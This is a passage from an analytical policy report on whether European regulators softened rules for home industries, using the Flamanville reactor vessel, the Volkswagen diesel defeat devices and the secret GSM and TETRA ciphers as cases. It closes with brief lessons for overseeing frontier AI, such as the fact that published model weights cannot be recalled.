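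Areva then had to show that the steel was good throughout a piece weighing more than 100 tonnes, and it could not test the inside without destroying the dome. It discussed the method with the ASN for several years before they settled on tests of a similar dome in 2011. Meanwhile, Areva went on machining and welding the real ones. In January 2014 EDF placed the vessel in the reactor building. At the end of that year the tests showed zones with too much carbon, which makes steel more brittle. In an impact test at 0°C, the steel in these zones absorbed less than the 60 joules it should have.

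The ASN made the defect public on 7 April 2015. In December its president wrote to Areva that the company had misjudged a known risk and had not chosen the best available technique. Areva carried out some 1,700 tests and measurements on three spare domes, and the ASN's expert group met three times to review the results. On 9 October 2018 the ASN approved the vessel on condition that EDF test how the steel ages with heat, carry out special checks during operation, and replace the lid by the end of 2024. The lid had to be replaced because nobody had shown that the checks could be done through the equipment on top of it. In 2023, with start-up by then due in 2024, the ASN dropped the deadline and let EDF keep the lid until the reactor's first long shutdown.

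The ASN had also demanded a review of every part that Le Creusot had forged for Flamanville, and later of much older parts. Inspectors found many failures in manufacture and quality control, and files that did not match what the forge had told its customers. In 2019 Paris prosecutors opened a judicial investigation into the records of 20 Flamanville parts. The suspected offences include the use of forged documents and endangering lives.

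### A champion too important to fail

A champion is too important to fail when its collapse would cost the state so much that everyone, including the champion, doubts whether an authority would ever refuse it anything. EDF was such a company. It supplied most of France's electricity, and in 2020 the state owned almost 84% of it, along with all of Areva SA, the company that kept Areva's liabilities. The state had put €7.5 billion of capital into the industry between 2016 and 2018, and it was counting on the Flamanville reactor to prove the design for export and for new French plants.

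The case that the ASN yielded to EDF and Areva starts with a change in the law. When the defect came to light, the rules had no exception for a vessel that failed the requirements. A decree of July 2015 and an order of that December created one for cases of "particular difficulty". The Cour des comptes found that the ASN could not have approved the lid without it, and thought it unusual for a safety authority to validate a breach of the original rules. EDF and Areva had installed the vessel before its qualification was complete, and EDF's staff seem to have believed in 2015 that there was no real backup plan. Critics can also point out that the ASN later relaxed its own deadline for the lid.

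Work on the decree may well have started before the ASN's announcement, because the decree followed it by less than three months and governments usually take longer than that to draft such texts. The exception also applies to any manufacturer's equipment.

The case for the ASN's independence rests on its actions. It published the defect when it could have kept quiet, demanded the tests and widened the inquiry to the Le Creusot forge. In July 2016 it suspended the certificate of a steam generator made there and installed in the Fessenheim 2 reactor, which then stood idle until spring 2018. It had already halted the pouring of safety-related concrete at Flamanville in 2008. In 2009 it joined the Finnish and British regulators in demanding changes to the EPR's control system, because the system that runs the reactor and the one that protects it were not independent of each other.

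The strongest evidence concerns eight welds where the main steam pipes pass through the containment wall. EDF had promised pipes of such high quality that a break would be extremely unlikely, and in return it did not have to study the effects of a break in full. In October 2013 a subcontractor found that a test weld was too brittle. EDF and Areva recognised the problem in 2015 and paused the work, but resumed it without solving the problem. EDF told the ASN only in 2017 and blamed the delay on poor internal communication.

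In June 2019 EDF proposed to start the reactor and postpone the weld repairs until about 2024. The ASN refused within two weeks. The decision delayed fuel loading by three years and added about €1.5 billion to the cost. EDF's chief executive discussed the consequences with the finance minister. EDF proposed a repair by remote-controlled robots only after the refusal, although Westinghouse was already using that technology.

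A regulator that simply served EDF would have accepted the 2019 proposal. The ASN probably treated the welds and the vessel differently because EDF could still repair the welds, at a cost, whereas replacing the bottom of the vessel would have meant taking apart much of a nearly finished reactor. There is also a technical explanation, since inspectors can check the bottom of the vessel during operation but perhaps not the lid, and the ASN put its time limit on the lid. The record does not clearly favor either explanation.

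The case of EDF's reactor vessel shows that the ASN lost much of its bargaining power when it let manufacture continue before the tests were done. The problem is worse for frontier AI, because nobody can recall published weights. The claim that France softened its rules for EDF is hard to test, because France approved no foreign reactors in these years and so nobody can compare how it treated a foreign vessel. The 2015 exception is evidence of pressure on the rules, but the ASN's 2019 refusal is stronger evidence against the claim.

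### How much of the delay came from safety rules

Many people in the industry blamed the regulator. Fluchère (2019), in *Les cinq maux de l'EPR*, listed the ASN and its new rules among five causes of the EPR's troubles. He had once run an EDF nuclear plant. Folz gives the only breakdown in figures, which EDF made from its 2015 estimate of the final cost:

| Cause | Share of the overrun in contracts | Share of the overrun in engineering |
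|---|---|---|
| More materials and work than planned | 35% | 27% |
| Mishaps and difficulties of a first reactor of its kind | 38% | 9% |
| Costs of the delay itself | 15% | 44% |
| Regulatory requirements unknown at the start | 12% | 20% |

New regulatory requirements account for about 14% of the two overruns combined. Folz calls the breakdown imprecise and at times arbitrary, but EDF had an incentive to attribute costs to the regulator where it could. A more serious limitation is that the 14% leaves out safety features the designers had chosen from the start. The breakdown classes the basin for molten fuel, for instance, as extra work. Safety in this wider sense made the EPR bigger and harder to build, with 1.8 times as much concrete as the previous series.

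The 2005 rules on pressure equipment did the most harm of the regulatory changes, mainly because they were unclear. The ASN published a guide to applying them in 2009 and revised it in 2012, and the rules themselves changed in 2015, while factories were already making the parts. By contrast, the review after the 2011 Fukushima accident added a local crisis centre at Flamanville but otherwise led to only minor additions there.

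No source divides the delay by cause, but part of it came from an unrealistic schedule. EDF planned to load fuel at Flamanville 46 months after pouring the first concrete. Its previous reactor, Civaux 2, had taken 98 months to reach that stage, and Chooz B1 had taken 142. A schedule based on those two reactors would have put fuel loading four to eight years later than EDF promised, which covers a third to nearly two-thirds of the final delay of twelve and a half years.

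Much of the remainder came from design and workmanship. EDF started building when it had barely begun the detailed design. It expected to need 5 million engineering hours but needed about 22 million, and it made some 4,500 changes along the way. Folz attributes about 11 months of delay to the foundation slab and the steel lining, where EDF had set flatness standards that builders could not meet and welders did poor work. Bad welds on the crane supports, which inspectors had passed, added more than 12 months. In 2010 Areva found defects in 80% of the welds on the vessel lid, and it was repairing them until 2015. France had not started building a reactor for 16 years, and both EDF and its suppliers had lost skilled people, especially welders.

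Two more EPRs, at Taishan in China, took 110 and 113 months to build, five years longer than planned but far less time than Flamanville. Folz points out that their builders learned from the Finnish and French sites, built two reactors side by side, kept the same managers on site throughout, and worked in a country that had been building nuclear plants without a break for about 20 years. France had largely the same conditions under the Messmer plan.

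The speed claim therefore does not explain Flamanville as a whole, although it partly explains the last stage. If the ASN had accepted EDF's proposal in 2019, the reactor might have started three or four years earlier. But EDF itself had set the standard for those welds, and Areva and its subcontractors had failed to meet it.

The IRSN complained that confidentiality clauses in some countries prevented it from getting raw operating data from EPRs abroad, which slowed its reviews and may have weakened their conclusions. This supports the claim that openness helps safety, though the withheld information was operating data and not the design.

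### The merger of 2025

In 2022 President Emmanuel Macron announced a new series of at least six reactors, and in 2023 his government proposed merging the ASN with the IRSN. The government argued that a single authority would pool scarce experts, avoid duplicated work and decide faster. The National Assembly rejected the merger that year, but parliament passed a law approving it in May 2024, and the merged authority, the ASNR, opened in January 2025. The law's official title, which the Cour des comptes quotes, describes it as a response to the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry.

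The IRSN's staff went on strike against the plan, and many scientists and members of parliament opposed it. Their main objection was that the experts who assess a risk should not work for the body that decides whether to accept it. Under the old system, the ASN sent EDF's files to the IRSN, which published its own opinion, often approving EDF's work but adding recommendations. Outsiders could therefore see where the ASN had departed from its experts' advice. Opponents also feared that a reorganisation would distract both bodies just as their workload was growing. The law partly addressed the main objection by requiring the ASNR to separate the staff who assess a case from those who decide it.

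Parliament also required the ASNR to report by July 2025 on its resources and on how the reform was going, as a member explained at an Assemblée nationale hearing that year. The merged authority kept the ASN's legal independence, and it is too early to say whether its decisions have become more lenient, but it is clearly under pressure. ASNR (2026) describes international enthusiasm for nuclear projects that brings calls to standardise and even simplify regulation, especially for small reactors.

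There is little reason to expect the merger to speed up construction much, since the IRSN's reviews do not appear among the main causes of delay at Flamanville. The first delay in the new programme also came from EDF, when reviewers judged at the end of 2023 that its design for the buildings around the reactor was not ready for the next stage.

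## Diesel cars: national authorities and their home manufacturers

It is easier to test whether authorities are lenient with their own champions in the car industry than in French nuclear power. European carmakers sell in one another's countries, whereas French nuclear officials never had to judge a foreign reactor. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated on emission tests, and Europe had to explain why none of its own authorities had noticed.

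The tests measured nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs. Diesel engines produce far more of them than petrol engines do, and by then diesels made up more than half of new cars in almost every member state.

### How Europe approved cars

Before selling a new model in the EU, a manufacturer needed a certificate, called a type approval, from one of the 28 national approval authorities. Every other member state then had to accept it. The authorities designated testing bodies, called technical services, to carry out or supervise the tests. The fullest account of this system is the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017). The committee of inquiry behind it held 47 hearings, according to EUobserver's *Dieselgate report 'cannot be ignored'*.

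The manufacturer chose the authority and usually the technical service, and paid fees to both. It often went to its home authority out of habit, but it could also look for low fees, quick decisions or a flexible reading of the rules. Many tests took place in the manufacturer's own laboratory while the technical service watched. Carmakers partly owned some technical services, and some services also sold them advice on emission tests. A service that ran extra tests on its own initiative would have had to pay for them and might have lost a customer. Authorities almost never refused an approval, because manufacturers withdrew their applications when they expected a refusal.

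Manufacturers in other EU industries also pay for their own approvals, and the Commission told the committee that it had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest. In the United States, however, carmakers' fees go to the Treasury, and Congress sets the EPA's budget.

Only the authority that had granted an approval could effectively withdraw it. Dutch officials who distrusted an Italian certificate could object and ask for mediation, but could not cancel it. Aircraft makers deal with a single European agency, so unlike carmakers they cannot choose which authority approves their products.

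The official test was a fixed laboratory cycle that lasted about 20 minutes at mild temperatures. Manufacturers knew its conditions exactly and could tune their engines to them. EU law did forbid the worst form of this, the defeat device, which is any part of the design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and uses them to weaken the emission controls in normal driving. A 2007 regulation banned such devices unless they were needed, for example, to protect the engine from damage. The EU had first adopted the ban in the 1990s, after American regulators caught manufacturers using them. But until 2016 carmakers, unlike lorry makers, did not have to tell the authorities how their emission controls behaved outside the test.

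### How the Volkswagen deception came out

The Commission's own scientists came close to finding the cheating. From about 2010 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), its in-house science service, confirmed that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. In April 2012 JRC staff reported by email on a diesel car that met its emissions limit only between 20 and 30°C. An official in the Commission's industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating", meaning that the manufacturer had tuned the car to the test. Nobody followed up the exchange, and the department's two most senior officials later told the committee that they had never heard of the email. In 2013 a JRC report discussed the possible use of defeat devices.

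The European Commission answered in its *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution of 4 April 2017* (2017) that the JRC's reports of 2011 and 2013 had raised no specific concerns and contained no concrete evidence. That may be accurate about the published reports, but it does not address the email, which concerned a particular car. In the Commission's defence, most experts at the time blamed the gap on an unrealistic test, not fraud.

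The decisive measurements came from the United States. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean (CAFEE, 2019). It hired CAFEE, the engine research centre of West Virginia University, to test diesels sold in America, where emission limits were stricter. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests. Researchers drove three cars fitted with portable instruments on motorways, in cities and in the hills of California, and took one of them on a trip of nearly 4,000 km to Washington State and back.

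On the road, one of the three cars emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. The third car met the limit except in the hills, where it emitted about ten times the limit. In a California government laboratory, the two Volkswagens passed easily, at about half and just over a third of the limit. The researchers warned that three cars were too few for general conclusions, but the large gap between the Volkswagens' laboratory and road emissions called for an explanation.

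American regulators' routine checks had missed the deception too, for about six years, but once the regulators had the university's results, they pressed Volkswagen to explain them. The company announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, which did not solve the problem, and on 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to California's regulator that the cars had a defeat device. The EPA issued its formal notice on 18 September, covering roughly 482,000 cars according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA later added cars with larger engines, bringing the American total to about 590,000, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Some of them emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars were affected worldwide, including some 8.5 million in the EU, roughly 14 times the American total.

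The case also bears on the claim that opening a technology to inspection makes it safer. The experts who spoke to the European Parliament committee agreed that reading the engine software in advance would not reliably expose a defeat device, because the software is too complex. The university tested ordinary cars without access to the software, using its own instruments on a route that nobody had announced to the manufacturer.

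### The findings of the parliamentary inquiry

Before September 2015 no national authority had searched for defeat devices or run any test beyond the official one when approving a car. The committee concluded that member states had broken their legal duty to enforce the ban. At least Germany, France, Italy and Luxembourg had evidence that manufacturers were designing emission controls around the test.

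National investigations after the scandal found that this was widespread. In a French programme, only 4 of 52 cars met their emission limit outside the laboratory, and the Dutch authority found unusual behaviour in 16 of 30. Some manufacturers switched off part of the emission controls below 17°C, and much of Europe is colder than that for much of the year.

The committee criticised the Commission almost as severely for never asking member states what they were doing to find defeat devices and for letting warnings stop at the lower levels of its staff. Janez Potočnik, the environment commissioner, had suggested examining what could be done about the diesel cars already on the road. Antonio Tajani, the industry commissioner, refused, saying the cars complied with the existing test.

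Industry pressure most clearly affected the replacement for that test. The JRC judged in November 2010 that portable instruments were good enough for official road tests, and a working group started in January 2011. More than half its participants came from the car industry, partly because the Commission lacked technical experts of its own, and they kept reopening questions the group had settled. Most member states did not attend. Six member states (Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania and Hungary) then blocked a majority for the first set of rules, which postponed the vote.

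When member states finally agreed on the new limits in October 2015, a month after the scandal broke, they let cars emit 2.1 times the legal limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80. From 2020 the factor for new models would fall to 1.5. The official reason was that portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. The committee replied that the margins went well beyond measurement error and that independent testers had already found cars that did better. It thought manufacturers had avoided the available technology to save money. This is evidence against the speed claim, because the equipment existed and the firms had either not fitted it or kept it from working.

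The committee could not compel witnesses to appear, and governments were slow to send it documents. The minutes it relied on record what officials said in meetings, but not what ministers or carmakers had asked of them beforehand. So its findings are stronger on what authorities failed to do than on why they failed to do it.

### What governments replied

Authorities in several countries told the European Parliament committee that a car only had to pass the laboratory test, and that they had no method for detecting defeat devices. Both replies are weak, because the law required cars to comply in normal use, and authorities could have tested cars on the road or at different laboratory temperatures, as several did within months of the scandal.

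Some governments also said that the exception for protecting the engine was unclear. Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, pointed out that the law did not oblige manufacturers to use the best available technology before invoking the exception. The complaint had some merit, because the Commission had never written the detailed rules on exceptions that the 2007 regulation called for. But no government had asked for clarification before the scandal, and in 2016 the Commission and most member states considered the text clear. In December 2020 the EU's Court of Justice read the exception narrowly, ruling that keeping an engine from ageing or clogging up did not justify a defeat device.

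Germany argued that it did not need to fine Volkswagen because a recall would bring the company's cars into line with the law. The committee found that no member state had penalised a carmaker by early 2017. Its report describes all recalls as voluntary in one passage and some as mandatory in another. By early 2017, Volkswagen had agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in the United States, or about $7,300 for each affected car there, on top of its settlements over the cars themselves. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018, but they were not the authority that had approved the cars.

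### Whether authorities favoured their own manufacturers

Much of this was neglect that benefited every carmaker. The weak road limits also applied to Japanese and American firms, so they count as deregulation rather than softening, although European manufacturers, which sold most of the diesels, gained the most. The eleven governments that opposed stricter limits all had car or car-parts factories, but the committee's list of them does not include Germany, which had the largest industry.

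The best evidence of favouritism is a dispute over Fiat Chrysler. Germany's approval authority, the KBA, concluded that some of the company's cars contained an illegal defeat device. Italy had approved those cars, and its officials disagreed. Because only Italy could withdraw the approval, the KBA could do no more than ask for mediation. In May 2017 the Commission opened legal proceedings against Italy. According to the European Parliament report, no authority found an illegal device in cars it had approved itself, except in the Volkswagens that the Americans had already exposed.

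That pattern supports the softening claim, but protecting home manufacturers is only one of two motives behind it. An authority that condemns a car it once approved also admits its own mistake, which would give it a reason for leniency even if the manufacturer were foreign. Germany also had an interest in showing that Volkswagen was not alone. In the United States, the EPA was hard on Volkswagen, but it had already pursued General Motors over defeat devices in 1995 and American makers of lorry engines in 1998.

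### Regulation 2018/858

The Commission had been working on a reform of type approval since 2010, and governments had rejected a more centralised system even before the 2007 rules. After the scandal, governments accepted more supervision. Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, still leaves approvals with national authorities and lets manufacturers choose among the technical services an authority has designated. But authorities must now check cars already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 vehicles newly registered in their country the year before.

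The Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls across the EU, and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules. It cannot add a fine where a member state has already punished the same breach, so this power is a backstop for when national authorities do nothing. Such a power would have let the Commission act without Italy's agreement in the Fiat Chrysler dispute.

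The Commission's scientists now regularly test cars from the market, but the Commission does not appear to have fined any manufacturer under the regulation. This might be because the threat of a large fine deters manufacturers from breaking the rules, or because the Commission is reluctant to confront a national authority and its home manufacturer together. Road tests, compulsory for new models since September 2017, probably did more to cut emissions than the threat of fines, because a car can no longer pass by keeping its emissions low only during a 20-minute laboratory test.

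### Regulators and public owners

National champions are often partly state-owned, as EDF was, and the German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the votes in Volkswagen. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) tested whether American regulators treat publicly owned facilities more leniently than private ones. They expected more lenient treatment because a fine on a town's waterworks falls on the same citizens the regulator is meant to protect, and because the regulator can hardly close the waterworks down. A public owner also has political allies who can help it appeal.

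They compared facilities that do the same job under the same law. For air pollution, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. For drinking water, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Their statistical models accounted for differences such as size, past violations, local poverty, state and year. They measured leniency only among facilities that had broken the rules.

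| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Breaking drinking water health rules | 14% more violations | Yes |
| Breaking water testing and reporting rules | 29% more violations | Yes |
| Any sanction for an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
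| A fine for an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that regulators treat them leniently. Only the result for fines is solid, at about five percentage points. Public owners' offences may also have been milder in ways the data do not capture. When the researchers included every type of large air polluter, the difference in violations was no longer significant.

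The study is also about ownership, not nationality, so it cannot show that regulators favour home firms over foreign ones. It does make one reason for softening more believable, which is that punishing a body the public depends on has drawbacks for the regulator. But regulators in the study still fined public owners, though a fifth less often, so this reason alone does not explain why European authorities had imposed no penalties at all by early 2017. Before the scandal, no approval authority had run a test that could have raised suspicion. Afterwards, most authorities accepted the manufacturers' argument that they weakened the emission controls to protect the engine.

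The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows that supervision can be weak without any proof of interference. Wirecard was in Germany's main share index when it collapsed in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold was missing. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed the work of the two German supervisors in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). One was a reporting panel that examined company accounts, and the other was the financial regulator BaFin, which could step in afterwards. Between 2016 and 2018 the panel did not select Wirecard's accounts for examination despite allegations in the press, and BaFin did not ask it to. BaFin also reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before it acted, and some of its market-abuse staff traded Wirecard securities. ESMA saw a heightened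 risk of political influence but no concrete evidence of it. Its review did not cover BaFin's most striking decisions, a two-month ban in 2019 on betting against Wirecard's shares and a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported the allegations. BaFin did not simply take the company's side, since it also had the panel examine Wirecard's accounts in 2019. One firm's history also cannot show whether a foreign firm would have fared worse.

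### Strict text, weak enforcement and the central supervisor

On paper, Europe and the United States had much the same protection against defeat devices, and the Commission described their definitions as very similar. American emission limits were lower, but that does not explain why the deception lasted in Europe, because Volkswagen's cars exceeded the European limits too. The difference lay in what regulators did when a car's emissions looked wrong, and in whether they could make the manufacturer explain them.

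A central supervisor removes some of the causes of lax supervision. Manufacturers cannot choose it for its low fees or flexible reading of the rules, and if it only checks other authorities' approvals, it has none of its own to defend. It is also further from any one country's carmakers. But the Commission had that distance before 2015, and it still relied on the industry for expertise, left its scientists' warnings without a reply from senior officials, and gave the commissioner responsible for industry the final say on polluting cars.

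EASA spent 20 months examining the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engineers could do the work themselves, and it had no duty to help anyone sell aircraft. Like EASA, the AI Office sits above the member states, but it belongs to a Commission that also promotes European AI. It also relies heavily on tests that developers run on their own models, much as approval authorities once relied on tests in carmakers' laboratories.

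## GSM and TETRA: open standards with secret encryption

The university team that exposed Volkswagen did so by measuring exhaust, without needing to read the company's software. Eavesdropping leaves no such trace, so weak encryption can go unnoticed for decades unless somebody examines the design. European phone and radio standards are therefore a good test of the claim that opening a technology makes it safer as well as more independent. GSM, the digital mobile phone standard that European operators began to develop in 1982, was open in most respects and spread around the world, but its designers kept the encryption secret. The designers of TETRA, a later standard for police and emergency radios, did the same.

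### What any manufacturer could read and build

In the early 1980s Western European countries ran or planned incompatible mobile networks, which kept markets small and equipment expensive. In 1982 the Netherlands and the Nordic countries persuaded CEPT, the conference of European postal and telecommunications administrations, to start work on a common system. Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser, who took part in the work, recount this history in *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication* (2013). Most members of the GSM group were state monopolies. Dupuis, who led the French delegation, recalls in *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (2007) that they usually protected their national equipment makers.

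France and West Germany nearly split the GSM project to help their own manufacturers. At a meeting in Madeira in February 1987, every other delegation preferred a radio technology to which most participants had contributed. The French and Germans backed a largely proprietary one that the manufacturer Alcatel was promoting, but gave way within three months. In September, operators from 14 countries signed a memorandum committing them to launch GSM networks in 1991.

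The European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, reserved radio frequencies through the *Council Directive of 25 June 1987*. Dupuis thinks the Commission did little to help because its experts doubted that the group would ever agree. *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks*, an academic study, credits the Commission with pivotal leadership. The directive began as a Commission proposal, so Dupuis's view is more accurate about the engineering than the politics.

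Ministers wanted a market large enough for European firms to improve their position abroad, according to the Council of the European Communities' *Council Recommendation of 25 June 1987* (1987). They also asked the operators to fully define the interfaces between phones, base stations and switching centres. The GSM group published about 5,000 pages of specifications in 1990. A company could follow them to build a phone and expect it to work on networks that other companies had supplied.

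Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen (2000) found in *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure* that many of the techniques essential to GSM were patented, which made the standard harder to use than to read. The large European suppliers exchanged licences with one another. Companies from outside Europe could not become full members of ETSI, the European standards institute that took over work on GSM in 1989.

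The first GSM networks opened in 1992, China adopted GSM as a national standard in 1994, and the system eventually had more than a billion customers. The open standard helped because it let manufacturers compete for the same orders. In *GSM MOU*, Temple (2007), who had proposed the memorandum, also credits the operators' joint commitment to buy and the appeal of a phone that worked abroad. Without committed buyers, the published specifications would probably have achieved much less.

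### The dispute over key length

Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up a phone's radio signal, so GSM encrypts calls between the phone and the base station with a cipher, which uses a secret key to make the signal unreadable to others. The published specifications described how the GSM ciphers, named A5, fitted into the system but left out the ciphers themselves. Operators received those under a confidentiality agreement and could pass them on to their manufacturers. Brookson, who was responsible for security in the operators' group, set out the modest aim in *GSM Security* (1994) that calls should be as secure as on the ordinary telephone network.

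Key length matters because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014) and Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK* summarise accounts of the negotiations that four engineers who had worked on GSM gave to the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. Jan Arild Audestad of the Norwegian operator Telenor said that the group had wanted 128 bits and that the British asked for 48. The West Germans objected because they wanted protection from East German spying. The negotiators settled on 64 bits with the last ten set to zero, which left 54 useful bits and about a thousandth as many possible keys as a full 64.

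Thomas Haug, who chaired the GSM group, said a British delegate had told him that the secret services wanted to eavesdrop more easily. Another engineer, Michel Mouly, said other countries had been involved too, but would not name them.

These are memories of events some 25 years earlier, and Haug's is second-hand, but they fit an older account. *How GCHQ kept the world's cellphones insecure* (ohuiginn, 2014) points out that in 1994 the Cambridge cryptographer Ross Anderson wrote of a "terrific row" among NATO signals agencies in the mid-1980s, in which the Germans argued for strong encryption. Anderson did not name his informants either. There was also a commercial reason for short keys, because export controls would have kept phones with 128-bit encryption out of communist Eastern Europe.

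### A weaker cipher for export

The original GSM cipher, A5/1, dates from 1988 and 1989, when only Western European operators had signed up. As operators elsewhere joined, the signatories expected trouble with export controls and asked a group of experts at ETSI for a second cipher, A5/2. ETSI's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996) reproduces the policy on who could use each cipher. Operators in CEPT countries and in full member states of COCOM, which coordinated the Western embargo on communist countries, could use A5/1. Others would get A5/2, and some embargoed countries could have GSM only with the encryption permanently disabled.

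ETSI had to design A5/2 to satisfy export controls, though it did not describe the cipher as weaker. Every organisation in the group consulted its national authority, and six authorities approved the result. The experts finished in under five months, ahead of schedule, because the need had become urgent. This is the opposite of the speed claim, because the rules that threatened to delay sales were limits on security.

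Anderson (1994) noted in *A5* that officials also changed their reason for keeping the GSM cipher secret, first calling it too strong to disclose and, a year later, too weak.

### How long the repairs took

Outsiders reconstructed both ciphers in 1999, and cryptographers showed within the month that A5/2 was extremely weak. ETSI's evaluators had reported that their mathematical analysis found nothing an eavesdropper could exploit in practice. They may have missed the weakness, or they may have judged the cipher by a lower standard than the public would have expected. Outsiders could not tell which, because the evaluators kept their detailed evaluation secret.

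In August 2003 three cryptographers published a more serious attack, and the industry began to withdraw A5/2. *A52 Withdrawal* (2016), by Osmocom, a project that writes open-source software for mobile networks, uses the minutes of standards meetings to reconstruct the withdrawal. Osmocom is a harsh critic of the industry, but it quotes the minutes at length. The board of the GSMA, the operators' association, had accepted the withdrawal by November 2004. In July 2006 some manufacturers still hesitated to remove A5/2 from their phones because operators, mainly in North America, were using it. The GSMA's security group replied that no encryption was preferable, since A5/2 gave no more protection. It closed the withdrawal programme in July 2007, when some operators were still changing over.

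The problem affected phones sold in Western Europe as well as those in export markets, because they all carried the weak cipher. The 1993 policy required future models to support both ciphers in order to keep export controls on phones to a minimum.

The industry published a stronger cipher, A5/3, in May 2002 and wanted phones and networks to support it by October 2004. In May 2007 the GSMA's security group found virtually no support for it. One reason was that much network equipment could not take a new cipher as a software update. The standards group did not start work on requiring that capability until 2009. Operators also had little reason to hurry because their customers could not see the difference. Some phones displayed a warning when a call was not encrypted, but operators could switch the warning off.

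At the end of 2009, the A5/1 cipher was 21 years old and still protected about 80% of the world's mobile calls, according to eWeek's *Mobile Phone Encryption Crack Downplayed by GSMA*. That December, the cryptographer Karsten Nohl announced that his team had broken it, though some in the industry thought he was exaggerating the danger. Deutsche Telekom announced its move to A5/3 after leaked documents revealed in 2013 that the American National Security Agency had bugged Angela Merkel's phone. According to *Computing*, the weak cipher was one reason the bugging was easy, but the publication offers no evidence that the agency exploited it.

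### TETRA and the 2023 disclosure

ETSI developed the TETRA standard in the 1990s, and manufacturers such as Motorola, Damm and Hytera build radios to it. TETRA came with four secret ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4. Zetter explains in *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* that ETSI designed TEA2 for European police, military, intelligence and emergency services, and TEA3 for the same kinds of users outside Europe. TEA1 and TEA4 were for commercial use.

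In 2023 three researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio and disclosed five vulnerabilities. Zetter reports in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that the researchers called one of these, a weakness in TEA1, an intentional backdoor. ETSI rejected the word and said that export rules had determined the cipher's strength. On either account, the designers knew that TEA1 was weaker than its users believed. Schneier (2025) argues in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* that the flaws stayed unknown for so long because the ciphers were secret.

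By then ETSI had designed three newer ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, and kept those secret too, two decades after the phone industry published A5/3. Zetter's *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green calling the idea of secret ciphers "crazy". In November 2023 ETSI announced that the responsible committee had decided to publish all seven TETRA ciphers. Critical Comms' *ETSI agrees to release TETRA algorithms to the public domain* (2023) describes a full consensus at a meeting attended by operators, users, manufacturers and governments. ETSI (2023) explained that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s, and that public scrutiny allows experts to find flaws before a cipher is widely used.

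Publication did not fix the radios already in service. The researchers spoke at the Chaos Computer Club's congress in Germany that December, and their programme summary mentions TEA1's spread throughout Europe and the "vast amount" of work still to do in critical infrastructure (CCC, 2023).

### What openness achieved

GSM's published interfaces gave European operators a choice of suppliers and European manufacturers a world market. They did nothing to protect calls, because the encryption algorithms were kept secret. GSM therefore shows that openness does not always bring both commercial benefits and security.

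Once outsiders could read the GSM and TETRA ciphers, they found weaknesses that official evaluators had either overlooked or kept quiet about, and both industries were forced to change. Publishing a flaw also makes anyone still using old equipment easier to attack. Zetter reports the researchers' reply that secrecy leaves intelligence agencies and well-funded criminals free to exploit flaws that users know nothing about. The delay in adopting A5/3 shows that publication achieves little when nobody has to install the better cipher.

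Governments demanded the weak encryption, and some of them were also backing a European standard. A state that values its independence may also want to be able to intercept communications. Sovereignty was just as much a reason for West Germany to want strong encryption, since it was worried about East German spies. The weakening did not favour any home manufacturer, because the rules divided the ciphers by the operator's country, regardless of who made the equipment. The case therefore does not support the softening claim, but it does show governments lowering a safety standard for their own reasons.

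### Publishing a safeguard and publishing a capability

Publishing a cipher gives away something different from publishing an AI model, which matters because supporters of open-weight AI could cite GSM and TETRA as a reason to publish models. ETSI's *Terrestrial Trunked Radio and Critical Communications Evolution (TCCE) Activity Report 2023* explains that a good cipher should remain just as secure when its design is public, because its strength lies in the length and randomness of the key. Since users keep their keys secret, an attacker who reads the design gains no new ability unless the cipher has a flaw, in which case the remedy is to replace it.

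A developer that publishes a model's weights, as Mistral did with Large 4, releases the capability itself and keeps nothing comparable to an encryption key. If the model can help people break into networks, everyone who downloads it gets that help and can also train away its refusals. How much harm this adds depends on what people could already download, and a model that trails the best open models may add almost none.

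People with outdated phones were the potential victims of the flaw, so they had a reason to want it fixed once they knew about it, whereas someone who plans to misuse an AI model has a reason to keep the old copy.

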